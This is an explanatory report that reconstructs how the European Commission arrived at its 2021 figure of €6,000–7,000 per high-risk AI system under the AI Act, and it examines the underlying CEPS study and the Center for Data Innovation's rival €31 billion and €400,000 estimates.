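# The European Commission's 2021 estimate that AI Act compliance costs €6,000–7,000 per high-risk AI system

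## The study behind the estimate, 2020 to early 2021: €29,277 per system

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, and estimated that its requirements would cost the supplier of an average high-risk AI system about €6,000 to €7,000. The estimate was for 2025 and for a system costing around €170,000 to develop.

The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by their use, and most of its requirements apply to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it does a job on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, or if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device. The provider, the firm that develops the system and places it on the market, must use suitable training data, keep technical records, tell buyers what the system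 can and cannot do, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate, robust and secure. Before sale, the system must also pass a conformity assessment, which is a check against these requirements. Either the provider or an independent organisation, called a notified body, carries out the assessment. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work.

Alongside the proposal, the Commission published an impact assessment, a staff document that weighs the costs and benefits of a planned law. Its cost data came from a study that the Commission had ordered from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the full cost of the requirements at €29,277 per system. The law did not yet have a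 text, so they started from the five requirements that the Commission had sketched in a 2020 White Paper. Their estimate therefore leaves out some duties in the 2021 proposal, such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

### How the sum works

The study uses the Standard Cost Model, which began in the Netherlands as a way to measure the burden of official paperwork. An analyst breaks a legal duty into activities, assigns a time to each, multiplies the hours by a wage and adds the cost of anything the firm has to buy. Renda and colleagues used the German government's version, which has standard times for tasks such as reading up on an obligation, checking data or holding a meeting, with longer times for more complex cases. They applied a wage of €32 an hour, the Eurostat average for the information and communication sector.

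Some of the entries are tiny. Stating the provider's identity and contact details takes 7 minutes. Describing the system's possible effects on safety and fundamental rights takes 1,505 minutes, or about 25 hours. Added up by requirement, the figures are these:

| Requirement | Minutes | Labour at €32 an hour | Staff posts and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5,180.5 | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
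| Documents and records | 2,231 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 6,800 | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 1,620 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 4,750 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 20,581.5 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The minutes add up to 343 hours. Of the €18,300 in the fourth column, €12,800 pays for a fifth of a full-time post: a twentieth for a data officer to manage records, a tenth for a data scientist to handle oversight, and another twentieth for robustness work. Security testing costs €5,000. The oversight table lists the remaining €500 as software, while the summary table lists it as extra data, a slip that does not affect the total. At €32 an hour, the €12,800 covers 400 hours, so the whole estimate amounts to 743 hours of work plus €5,500 of purchases.

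The study also gives the training-data total as 5,180.5 minutes, but the columns add up to 4,700.5, so it overstates the cost by €256. For security, it lists 30 hours of outside specialists at €200 an hour as €5,000, but the correct figure is €6,000. It also mentions penetration testing (a simulated attack on the system) at €5,000 to €10,000, yet its total includes only €5,000 for all security work. A firm that needed both would pay €6,000 to €11,000 more than that.

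The estimate for human oversight has the weakest basis of the five. Renda and colleagues wrote that the requirement did not fit the standard tables easily. They did not know how many existing systems lacked enough oversight, what kind of oversight would satisfy the law, or whether compliance would mean redesigning the system. They therefore assumed some extra staff time, a software upgrade and training for every system. They also did not distinguish between providers and deployers, whereas the European Commission counted the time spent on oversight as a yearly cost to the deployer. Oversight and robustness together make up 63% of the €29,277, and the Commission's much lower figure depends largely on how it treated them.

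The study is also unclear about what period the €29,277 covers, describing it in some places as an annual cost and in others as the cost over the life of an average application. Some of the work, such as reading the rules, happens once, while the staff posts are priced by the year. When the team scaled the figure up to the whole market, they counted it once, against the money invested in AI that year. For a system in service for five years, the fifth of a post alone would cost €64,000.

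### Where the €170,000 comes from

The study expresses €29,277 as 17.22% of the cost of building an AI system, which it puts at €170,000. That figure is $200,000 converted to euros, a round number within a range of $100,000 to $300,000 for a customised system. The range comes from price guides on the websites of three companies, WebFX, Azati and Quytech. A page later, the study gives the bottom of the range as $6,000.

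That is a weak source for a number on which so many percentages rest, but Renda and colleagues call the exact value "of secondary importance", and for their purpose they have a point. They wanted a total for the economy, and obtained it as follows:

total cost = (value of the AI market ÷ value of one unit) × cost per unit

An "AI unit" here is €170,000 worth of AI development, not a product, so a system that costs €340,000 counts as two units and has twice the compliance cost. Halving the reference value would double the number of units, but the total compliance cost would stay the same if experts also halved their estimate of the cost per unit, because the total depends on the ratio of that estimate to the reference value.

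The condition is demanding, though. The standard tables give minutes for tasks, and it is hard to see why reading the rules should take a third as long for a system that cost a third as much. The defence fails altogether for a single firm. By the study's logic, bringing a €50,000 system into compliance would cost about €8,600. If the hours in the tables are fixed, it would cost €29,277, more than half the system's development budget. €29,277 is therefore the cost per system only for a system worth €170,000.

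### What the experts disputed

The team tested its numbers at two workshops, one with businesses and one with accreditation and standards bodies, and followed up with a questionnaire and interviews. The sharpest disagreement was over the wage of €32 an hour, which most of the experts at a workshop in October 2020 said was too low for AI specialists. Renda and colleagues kept the figure, arguing that their critics worked in the richer economies and that an EU average was a reasonable reference point.

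An average across countries answers only half of the experts' complaint. They also objected to the occupation, because €32 is the mean hourly wage for a sector that includes many people who are not data scientists. Labour makes up 81% of the total cost, and each extra euro on the hourly wage adds €743. At €50 an hour, the same tasks would cost about €42,650, a quarter of the unit's value.

The total excludes outside legal advice and consultancy fees. Companies told the team that they would need lawyers for every part of compliance, above all for training data, record-keeping and information duties, where the new rules might conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Keeping datasets for inspectors, for example, is hard to reconcile with a duty to hold as little personal data as possible. The companies asked the team to include legal fees under each requirement. The team declined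 because nobody could yet say how many hours a single AI product would need, and no market price existed for such work. It did collect hourly rates, which ranged from €250 to €1,600. At those rates, twenty hours of advice would add between €5,000 and €32,000, and the higher figure is more than all the other costs in the table combined.

The study also leaves out most start-up costs. Its estimates describe an industry that has already adjusted to the law, and the team thought it "almost futile" to estimate the cost of adjusting before the requirements and testing standards were settled. Together with the wage and the legal fees, this omission makes €29,277 look low for a firm starting from nothing in the first years of the law.

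### The deduction for business as usual

Few firms start from nothing, however. Anyone who sells AI has reasons to test it and to keep some records, and the Standard Cost Model subtracts the share of the cost that firms would bear even without the law. This share is the business-as-usual factor. Renda and colleagues had no survey of what AI developers were already doing, so they built the factor from a proxy:

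1. They ranked 17 sectors by data intensity, using an index by van der Marel and colleagues from 2016. Their reasoning was that a sector which handles a lot of data will know more about managing it and about the rules that apply.
2. They updated the index to 2020, assuming growth of between 16.25% for the IT industry and 40% for farming and for oil and gas.
3. They divided each sector's score by that of the IT industry to get a level of preparedness. IT scores 1, and transport 0.0416 ÷ 0.3697, or about 0.11.
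4. They assumed that no sector could save more than 50% of the compliance cost. IT therefore saves 50%, and transport 0.11 × 50%, or 5.63%.
5. They let preparedness grow every year from 2021, by 5% at first, then by 10%, 50%, 75% and finally, in 2025, by 100%, with the IT industry's level as the ceiling.

By 2025, finance has caught up with IT and saves 50%, while health saves 43%, manufacturing 26% and farming 8%. The average saving, weighted towards sectors that are larger and use more AI, is 36.37%. Subtracting this saving from €29,277 leaves €18,629 per unit, or 11% of €170,000.

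About three quarters of the reduction comes from the last step. With preparedness held at its 2020 level, the average saving is about 9% and the cost per unit stays near €26,500. The growth rates in step five and the 50% ceiling are both assumptions; a ceiling of 30% would have left about €22,900 in 2025. The team justified the rise in preparedness partly on the grounds that companies would grow familiar with their new obligations. Familiarity does save firms money, but they still do the remaining work because of the law, so the 36% mixes true business as usual with learning. The figure may still be about right for a firm with good engineering habits, but the study did not observe such a firm for comparison.

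### The separate cost of certification

The costs so far are for meeting the requirements. Proving compliance costs extra, and the study estimates the cost of two ways to do it, both modelled on the EU's rules for medical devices.

In an EU-type examination, a notified body examines one product. The study estimates that this costs €23,000 for a product that needs no other certificate. The provider spends 150 hours on the technical file, a figure taken from an earlier Commission study of laptops, which comes to €4,800 at €32 an hour. The notified body spends 49 hours on review, testing and audit at €300 to €400 an hour and charges €18,200. If the product has to go through a conformity assessment anyway, the team halves the cost of the paperwork and the testing, and the total falls to €16,800. The two totals are equal to 10% to 14% of the cost of an AI unit. National certificates for the security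 of IT products cost somewhat more, at €25,000 to €35,000 in France and about €40,000 in the Netherlands.

This cheaper route may not be available in practice. People from the medical-device industry told the team that notified bodies rarely examine software in this way, because they lack the expertise, cannot test a program exhaustively and fear the legal consequences of missing a defect.

Under the alternative, full quality assurance, the notified body audits the firm's quality management system (its documented procedures for controlling how it designs, tests and monitors its products) and then reviews each product's documentation. Renda and colleagues took the costs of this option mainly from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a firm of 100 employees bringing one medical device to market. They presented the figures at their workshop,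 where six of 11 respondents thought them the most realistic.

| Cost | New quality system | Upgrade of an existing one |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up or upgrade | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Staff training | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Audit of the quality system | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 |
| Set-up of an information security system | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Audit of the security system | €32,550 | €32,550 |
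| Documentation of the quality system | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| Documentation of the product | €10,000–30,000 | €10,000–30,000 |
| Notified body's review of the product | €3,000–7,500 | €3,000–7,500 |
| One-off total | €193,000–330,050 | €117,750–174,800 |
| Yearly upkeep | €71,400 | €71,400 |

The study swaps the two column headings. Upkeep consists of €9,000 for an annual audit and €62,400 for one full-time employee. The study includes that salary for both kinds of firm, although it describes the expense as indistinguishable from business as usual for a company that already runs a quality system.

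The largest numbers in the study are weakly supported, because they rest on one expert's account of one kind of firm and the agreement of six people. Unlike the €29,277 per system, most of the money is a cost per firm, which a company pays once and can spread over all its products. Adding the two figures would count some internal testing twice, because the €29,277 already covers it and an expert's range of €10,000 to €30,000 for product documentation included it too. The European Commission later proposed that most systems on the high-risk list should need only an internal check by the provider. Those providers would still need a quality system, but without the outside audits and reviews the one-off total drops to between €124,900 and €224,900.

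For smaller firms, Renda and colleagues treated about half of most one-off costs as fixed, scaled the rest to the number of staff, and left the yearly upkeep costs unchanged. A firm of 50 people without a quality system would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one product, and by the same formula a firm of ten would pay roughly €177,000 to €252,000. Some of the companies interviewed said they might stay out of regulated AI altogether. The team accepted that the upfront cost could keep new entrants away from high-risk systems, but expected the effect on the survival of small firms to be moderate, since many would buy certified systems rather than build their own.

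The Commission released the study on 21 April 2021, the same day as its proposal. The study's conclusion puts the cost of compliance at roughly 17% of total AI investment, but that sentence does not repeat that the share applies before the business-as-usual deduction and only to systems that the requirements cover. The trade press reported the figure in that form, as in DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*.

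## April 2021: how the Commission reached €6,000–7,000

The Commission took over the study's five cost items unchanged and published a figure less than a quarter as large. As Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, pointed out, it read some of the numbers differently and left out whole categories of cost, so the study and the impact assessment are separate sources. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) does not set the reduction out as a single sum, but its tables and text contain every step:

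| Step | Change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The study's full cost | | €29,277 |
| Remove robustness and accuracy | −€10,733 | €18,544 |
| Move human oversight to the deployer | −€7,764 | €10,780 |
| Round to "around €10 000" | −€780 | €10,000 |
| Keep two thirds, to allow for business as usual | −€3,333 | €6,667 |

Dropping two of the five items accounts for 82% of the fall, the deduction for business as usual for 15%, and rounding for 3%. The rounding is generous, since the unrounded sum of €10,780 is closer to €11,000. Two thirds of €10,780 is €7,187, just outside the published range, but deducting the study's exact 36.37% instead of a third gives €6,859, which is within it.

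The principle behind the reduction is hard to fault, because a company that would test its product anyway would save nothing on testing if the law were repealed. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by the researchers who wrote the study, calls subtracting business as usual common practice. The European Commission also had reasons to think that its figure might be too high. Firms that sell high-risk systems face a sceptical public and have to take more care than the average AI developer. And without an EU law, member states would probably pass their own, which could cost firms as much or more if the rules conflicted. The Commission made no deduction for either. But subtracting business as usual is justified only if firms really do the work that was subtracted, and that needs checking.

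### Robustness and accuracy

The Commission removed this item, the largest of the five, because anyone who wants to sell an AI system has to make sure that it works, so only firms below the normal standard would face the cost. In an annex, it argued that including the cost for an average company would be "misleading" unless a large share of providers sold inaccurate or non-robust products, and it knew of no evidence that they did.

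However, the item covers much more than checking that a product works. Renda and colleagues split the staff time into 1,205 minutes for accuracy, 2,405 for robustness and 1,140 for security. At €32 an hour, the accuracy work costs €643, or 6% of the €10,733. Even if the data scientist's share of a post (€3,200) went entirely on accuracy, the two together would make up little more than a third of the total. Much of the remaining work is attacking the model with inputs designed to fool it, bringing in outside experts and testing security. A company that sells software for screening job applicants has a commercial reason to check that its rankings look sensible, but much less reason to pay people to break the system.

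A cost of zero may be right for a typical firm, but the Commission later multiplied its figure across the whole market, so it needed a mean that included the firms below standard. If one provider in five had to start this work from nothing, the mean would rise by about €2,100. CEPS was more cautious than the Commission in its study, where it wrote that companies could safely be assumed to meet "parts of the requirements" already, and gave accuracy as the example.

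### Human oversight

The European Commission treated oversight as a running cost for the deployer (the "user" in the impact assessment) and put it at €5,000–8,000 a year, or about a tenth of a full-time post. This fits the study's figure of €7,764, of which €6,400 is a tenth of a data scientist's yearly salary.

It fits only part of the duty. Article 14 of the European Commission's proposal, *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and to build in oversight measures where technically feasible. The Commission's annex lists a stop button and changes to a system's design among the possible tasks. The study had not estimated the cost of redesign, so once the oversight item moved to the deployer, the estimate included no oversight costs for the provider.

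Moving a cost to someone else does not reduce the total cost of the law. The European Commission itself wrote a few pages later that it is economically irrelevant whether the user or the developer bears an obligation, because developers pass their costs on. Oversight would cost each deployer €25,000–40,000 over five years, several times the provider's €6,000–7,000, and a system with twenty deployers would incur the oversight cost twenty times.

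One of the three items that the Commission kept also includes a yearly cost. The €4,390 for documents and records includes €3,200 for a twentieth of a data officer's working year, but the Commission lists the whole €6,000–7,000 as a one-off expense. If the data officer's work continues for as long as the system is on sale, four more years of it would add €12,800, before any deduction for business as usual.

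### Is business as usual subtracted twice?

The study's 36.37% is an average firm's expected saving in 2025 across all five items, or €10,648 per system. The Commission removed the entire robustness and accuracy item, which costs €10,733, so it had already subtracted €85 more than that saving. It then cut the remaining costs by another third.

Neither document tests the two deductions against each other, but the study's figures allow it. Leaving oversight aside, the provider's four items come to €21,513:

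| Treatment of business as usual | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|
| Subtract 36.37% from all four items | about €13,700 |
| Remove robustness and accuracy, subtract nothing else | €10,780 |
| Do both, as the Commission did | €6,000–7,000 |

The Commission's figure implies that providers would do roughly 70% of the required work even without the law, but the study put that share at no more than 50% in any sector.

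The study inferred savings from each sector's data intensity, not item by item. Data intensity is a plausible guide to how well a firm keeps records or manages training data, but a poor guide to whether it tests its models against attack. The Commission could therefore defend its figure by applying the 36% only to data, records and information, the three items it kept, and judging robustness separately. But the impact assessment does not make this argument, which would still need evidence that firms already do all the robustness work. By the study's own method, the Commission subtracted business as usual twice, and a single deduction would have produced a figure between one and a half and two and a third times as high.

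The one-third reduction applies only to 2025. Renda and colleagues' yearly totals imply a saving of about 10% in 2022, when they expected the law to take effect, 13% in 2023 and 21% in 2024. At those rates, the same three items would cost about €9,700 in 2022 and €8,600 in 2024. A provider new to the rules faces costs closer to the 2022 figure, whatever the calendar year.

### What the figure leaves out

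Several costs appear elsewhere in the impact assessment or the study but are not part of the €6,000–7,000:

| Cost | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | €5,000–8,000 a year | Each deployer, where the use requires it |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 per system | Providers below the normal standard |
| Notified body's review of documentation | €3,000–7,500 per product | Providers that need an outside check |
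| Notified body's audit of the quality system | €1,000–2,000 a day, then smaller yearly audits | Providers that need an outside check |
| Set-up of a quality management system | €80,100–160,100 for a firm of 100 people | Providers that have none |

The outside check applies to a minority of high-risk systems: safety components of products that already go through one, and systems that identify people remotely in public places by their faces or other biometric data. In some cases, these providers could avoid the check by following harmonised standards. The €3,000–7,500 pays a notified body to read the documentation for one to two and a half days. The Commission left out the study's larger estimate of €10,000–30,000 for writing that documentation.

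The European Commission gave a daily rate for the audit but no number of days. In the study, the audit costs €32,550–65,100 in total at €1,550 a day, or 21 to 42 days. The Commission's cost table lists the audit as "€1000 – 2000 per day", so anyone who reads only the table would struggle to guess that the audit could cost several times as much as the €6,000–7,000 a few lines above it.

The estimate's largest omission is the cost of a quality management system. In the main text, the Commission assumed that companies whose products go through outside assessment already have one, and that sellers of remote biometric identification would have one because no customer would risk its reputation on a system without proper quality control. The first assumption is reasonable, since existing product-safety law often requires such a system. In the annex, the Commission went further, writing that companies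 supplying high-risk AI "in general" already have a quality management system or would introduce one because of public scrutiny. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff repeated this argument to a reporter in response to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that had included the cost.

The wider claim matters because Article 16 of the proposal requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. Article 17 lists what the quality management system must contain, including written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting. Even providers that may assess their own systems under Article 43, such as sellers of hiring or credit-scoring software, must verify that their quality management system meets Article 17. The European Commission made the duty proportionate to the provider's size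 but did not exempt any provider for being small.

The Commission cited no survey of whether these self-assessing firms already had such systems in 2021, and the study suggests that many may not have. Renda and colleagues reported that most established medical-device companies had a quality system, but thought small firms less likely to have one and warned that many companies in lightly regulated industries might face a substantial one-off cost. They also described software companies that had to certify a quality system for the first time because of new medical-device rules. A start-up that sells software for ranking job applicants resembles those companies more than it resembles a maker of heart monitors. Even a firm with a system would have to adapt it, and Renda and colleagues put that cost at €5,380, nearly as much as the Commission's whole estimate.

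### From one system to the whole economy

To estimate the cost for the EU, the Commission first expressed its figure as a share of the €170,000 that an average system costs to develop. It wrote "roughly 4-5%". The correct share is 3.5% to 4.1%, and 4–5% of €170,000 would be €6,800–8,500. The rest of the calculation is short:

1. Two market forecasts put AI investment in the EU in 2025 at about €30 billion and €65 billion. The Commission used the higher one.
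2. It took 4–5% of €65 billion, which is €2.6–3.25 billion, and rounded this to €3 billion. This would be the cost if the law covered all AI.
3. It assumed that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. That share of €3 billion is €150–450 million, which the Commission widened to €100–500 million.

The error in the percentage matters little here, since using 3.5–4.1% would give about €115–400 million, still within the published range. But the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives only the 4–5% and the €100–500 million, without the €6,000–7,000, so its readers would infer a slightly higher cost per system.

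The 5–15% share affects the total far more, as each percentage point adds €30 million. The European Commission did not derive it from a count of systems, and evidence on the share came only later. The Commission explained that the legislator had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses, and that the share should be small because the law would cover only exceptional circumstances. Renda and colleagues had used 10% and said that "the actual proportion is unknown". Both calculations also assume that high-risk systems' share of investment equals their share of applications. If high-risk systems cost more to build than the average AI product, as medical or biometric systems may well do, their share of investment would be larger.

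With the higher market forecast and a 10% share, the study's estimate for 2025 is €726 million. The Commission's method gives about €300 million. The gap comes entirely from the Commission's lower cost per system, because both calculations use the same market figures.

The total also excludes the cost of oversight, according to a note under the Commission's summary table. By a rough calculation, an investment of €65 billion would pay for about 382,000 systems at €170,000 each, of which 19,000 to 57,000 would be high-risk. If each high-risk system had a single deployer who spent €5,000–8,000 a year on oversight, the cost would be between €96 million and €459 million a year. Adding this would roughly double the published total, even though the calculation ignores systems built in earlier years and those with more than one deployer.

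The Commission separately estimated the cost of outside checks at around €100 million. The study had put conformity assessment at €727 million in 2025, because it assumed that every high-risk system would go through an EU-type examination. The Commission had good reason to depart from the study here, since the proposal lets most providers check their own systems.

### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's objections

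A draft impact assessment has to pass the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal reviewer, before publication. The board rejected the first draft after a meeting on 16 December 2020. Most of its criticism concerned the policy options and the link with planned liability rules, but it also objected that the draft did not show clearly how large the costs were for the systems the law would regulate, or whether fixed costs could shut small firms out of the market. The Commission reworked the cost section and added comparisons with other laws. One came from a survey in which 40% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than €10,000 on GDPR compliance in the first year.

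The board approved the second draft in March 2021 with one remaining criticism, about costs. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) says the draft "does not clearly justify the presented cost levels" and gives no sources for them. The board asked for a detailed account of where and why the figures differed from the study's.

A cost table from that draft is attached to the opinion. It already contains the €6,000–7,000 per application and the same figures for oversight, documentation review and audits that the Commission published in April. After the board's criticism, the Commission kept these numbers and added an explanation in an annex. It wrote that it had rounded the study's results because exact euros would suggest a precision that the method could not support. It had left out robustness and quality management because companies do these anyway, and had listed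 oversight separately because it is mainly a recurring cost for users. This explanation may still be correct, but the board had asked for justification, and the annex contains no new data on how providers test their systems or manage quality.

The board was also worried about small firms. In response, the European Commission compared its €6,000–7,000 with the yearly value added of smaller businesses. The cost is about 4% of the €174,000 for an average small or medium-sized enterprise, and 9–10% of the €69,000 for an average micro-enterprise, which has fewer than ten employees. The Commission concluded that the requirements "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs". It was less sure in a passage added after the board's second opinion, which said that free advice and test facilities would offset only part of the cost, and that whether some small firms stayed out of high-risk markets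 would depend on the competition they faced.

Both statements are based on the €6,000–7,000 and the fee for a notified body's review, and neither includes the cost of setting up a quality management system. Under the study's formula for smaller firms, a company of nine people would pay about €44,000 to €87,000 for that. An AI developer of that size probably produces more than the average micro-enterprise, but if it has no quality system, this expense is the most likely to determine whether it enters the market.

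## July to December 2021: the €31 billion and €400,000 claims and the replies

On 25 July 2021, three months after the proposal, the Center for Data Innovation (CDI) published a far larger estimate by Benjamin Mueller, one of its policy analysts. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* put the cost to the EU economy at €31 billion over five years and projected that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. The press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that a small or mid-sized firm could pay up to €400,000 for a high-risk system, which would take about 40% of the profit of a business with a turnover of €10 million. CNBC ran the story the next day, according to ITIF's *Europe’s Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021), and the payments news site PYMNTS followed with *EU’s AI Law Will Have ‘Chilling’ $36B Impact,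 Study Says*.

Barczentewicz and Mueller's *More Than Meets The AI* (2021), a later CDI report on the same law, describes CDI as part of the nonprofit, nonpartisan Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), with staff in Washington and Brussels. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft among its donors of more than $10,000, though the list covers a recent year, not 2021. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) named government-affairs and policy staff from Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and Google on ITIF's board at the time. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* (2020) also records a two-year grant of $100,000 to ITIF. Several of ITIF's backers would have had to comply with the Act, which is a good reason to check CDI's numbers but not to reject them. The Next Web called the calculations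 "fuzzy, cherry-picked math" but did not redo them.

### Rebuilding the €31 billion

The figure matches the support study's projections for the whole EU. Renda and colleagues took two forecasts of the world AI market, a high one from 2020 and a low one from 2018, and assumed that the EU would account for 22% of it, which put EU investment in 2025 at €66.3 billion or €31.7 billion. They first calculated compliance costs at €29,277 for every €170,000 invested, assuming that the law covered every AI system and that no firm already did any of the required work. They then deducted the cost of work firms would do anyway and assumed that only 10% of systems were high-risk.

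| € million | All AI, no deduction (high forecast) | All AI, after business as usual (high forecast) | 10% of AI, after business as usual (high forecast) | 10% of AI, after business as usual (low forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,661 | 2,409 | 241 | 84 |
| 2022 | 3,829 | 3,451 | 345 | 131 |
| 2023 | 5,510 | 4,788 | 479 | 196 |
| 2024 | 7,929 | 6,299 | 630 | 279 |
| 2025 | 11,410 | 7,261 | 726 | 347 |
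| Five years | 31,340 | 24,210 | 2,420 | 1,040 |

The study gives yearly figures but doesn't add them up into five-year totals. The total is CDI's €31 billion if every AI system is covered and nothing is deducted. Applying the study's own 10% share and business-as-usual deduction reduces it to €1.0–2.4 billion.

In its September 2021 rebuttal, CEPS guessed that Mueller had instead multiplied all AI investment from 2021 to 2025 by 17%. That also gives about €31 billion, since 17% of €182 billion is €30.9 billion. The press release put the cost in 2025 at €10.9 billion, which fits neither method and differs from the study's €11.4 billion.

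CEPS objected that the main costs apply only to high-risk systems and that Mueller had ignored business-as-usual costs. The first error is much larger. Applying the main costs to only 10% of AI cuts CDI's total from €31.3 billion to €3.1 billion, and deducting business-as-usual costs removes another €0.7 billion.

Some of Mueller's choices were reasonable. Renda and colleagues thought the higher market forecast more likely, and the Commission used a similar one. The study's conclusion also related the 17% to total AI investment. But Mueller's own press release explained that the Act sorted AI into three categories, and the study's projection for high-risk systems comes only five pages after the one for all AI.

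CEPS's comparison leaves out certification, which makes it a little too favourable to the law. With certification included, the study's yearly totals on the high forecast add up to €4.4 billion over the five years. That is probably too high, since the proposal lets most providers check their own systems, but it is still only a seventh of €31 billion. CDI's period also starts too early. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, expected the law in 2023 at the earliest, and the study's totals for 2021 and 2022 make up €6.5 billion of the €31 billion.

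### Does 35% of the economy count as high-risk?

A Commission official told Tech Monitor that CDI had multiplied the compliance percentage by all AI investment rather than only the high-risk part. Mueller replied that the sectors covered by the high-risk label produced up to 35% of the economy's value added, and that the 10% high-risk share was arbitrary. He had a point about the 10%, which was only an assumption.

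His answer does not justify the €31 billion figure. If 35% of AI were high-risk, the study's figures would give €11.0 billion over five years before deducting business-as-usual costs, and €8.5 billion after. When a WIRED reporter covered the dispute in September, Mueller said that it "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk", as ITIF quoted him. He was right, but his €31 billion figure had assumed that all AI systems would be high-risk.

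The 35% is also a poor measure of what the law covered. According to CEPS, Mueller counted education, finance and insurance, health, IT, technical and scientific activities, social work and critical infrastructure, with a combined value of €3.4 trillion. The Act lists specific uses rather than whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not a timetabling tool. The list does not include IT or scientific services.

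Counting by sector can miss high-risk systems as well. A supermarket chain that screens job applicants with AI uses a high-risk system, and so may a factory whose machines have AI safety components, but Mueller's list includes neither retail nor manufacturing. A sector's value added is therefore neither an upper limit on the high-risk share nor a good estimate of it. Finding that share would require counting systems by use, which neither side had done in 2021.

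### The 20% fall in investment

Mueller attributed the fall in investment to the deterrent effect of compliance costs. If the law added 17.22% to the price of all AI, a company with a fixed budget could buy about 15% less of it, so a fall of almost 20% would require companies to cut their budgets too. If only a tenth of AI bore the extra cost, the average price would rise by 1.7%, which seems too small an increase to reduce total investment by a fifth. A large fall within high-risk AI is more plausible, particularly among firms that would need a quality system first.

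The forecast also conflicts with the €31 billion estimate, which assumes that investment grows as planned. If companies bought 20% less AI, they would have 20% less to bring into compliance, and the total would fall to about €25 billion. Deterred investment can still be a serious loss, but the introduction to ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) lists it among the "unquantifiable" costs that the estimate excludes.

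### €400,000 for a small firm

The €400,000 claim has a firmer source. In the support study, setting up a quality management system and taking one product through assessment costs up to €330,050, and a year's upkeep costs €71,400, which makes €401,450 in total. CEPS objected that its original numbers were different and that CDI had "probably simply added" the two. But Renda and colleagues had done the same addition in their section on smaller enterprises, which gives a range of €264,400 to €401,450.

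The trouble is that few firms would pay it. The €401,450 is a first-year cost for a company that:

- has 100 employees;
- has no quality management system;
- needs a notified body to assess its product;
- and pays the highest price in every range.

Tech Monitor reported that CDI meant a business with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. For 50 employees, the study's range is €216,000 to €319,000. The press release also described a typical firm that "deploys" a high-risk system, but CEPS pointed out that only providers need a quality management system. A company that buys software for ranking job applicants does not have to set one up.

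Most providers on the high-risk list also would not need a notified body. Without the outside audits and reviews, a firm of 100 people would pay €187,000 to €287,000 in the first year. Established makers of regulated products tend to have a quality system already, so the full cost would fall on unusual cases, such as a start-up selling face recognition for public places.

The Commission official called the €400,000 a "truly exceptional case", which is fair for the full amount. The official reasoned that product-safety legislation already covers most of these companies, but that does not apply to sellers of hiring or credit-scoring software, who could face costs of 50% to 70% of that amount.

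The 40% fall in profit follows from an assumed profit margin. *The Potential Impact of the European Commission’s Proposed AI Act on SMEs*, published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, gives the average margin for small and medium-sized firms as 10%. A firm with a turnover of €10 million would then make €1 million in profit, and €400,000 is 40% of that. Most of the €400,000 is a one-off expense, so in the second year the firm would pay €71,400, or about 7% of its profit.

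### If firms already do the work, is the law needed?

The Commission had left robustness and accuracy out of its estimate because it considered them business as usual. In Tech Monitor, Mueller argued that if the Commission believed companies already did this work, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". A spokesperson replied that fundamental rights and safety "cannot be left to the good will of companies".

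Mueller had found a real weakness. Requiring a firm to run tests it already runs adds no cost and makes nobody safer. If the law improves testing, someone has to do and pay for the extra work. The spokesperson's answer explains why a law might be worth having even if most companies are careful, since it would bind the careless ones. But then the cost of the careless companies' extra testing belongs in the estimate, and the €6,000–7,000 includes none of it.

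The same reasoning counts against CDI. By deducting nothing, Mueller assumed that no AI company in Europe would check accuracy or keep records unless a law forced it to. If that were true, the need for regulation would be much greater than the Commission had suggested. Mueller was therefore inconsistent in using the highest possible cost for his own estimate and then arguing from the Commission's low one that the law was unnecessary.

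Even if every firm were careful, the law would still serve a purpose, because a hospital or a bank cannot easily see how a supplier tested its system. The duties to document the system and inform users would let buyers and inspectors check. The Commission kept the costs of these duties in its figure.

Mueller challenged the Commission to reimburse companies for their spending on quality management if it really believed that they would have none. The spokesperson pointed instead to the support measures in the Coordinated Plan on AI, a policy programme adopted with the proposal. The reply did not settle whether the Commission had left out a large cost, as it would have if many companies lacked a quality system. If hardly any lacked one, reimbursing them would cost little.

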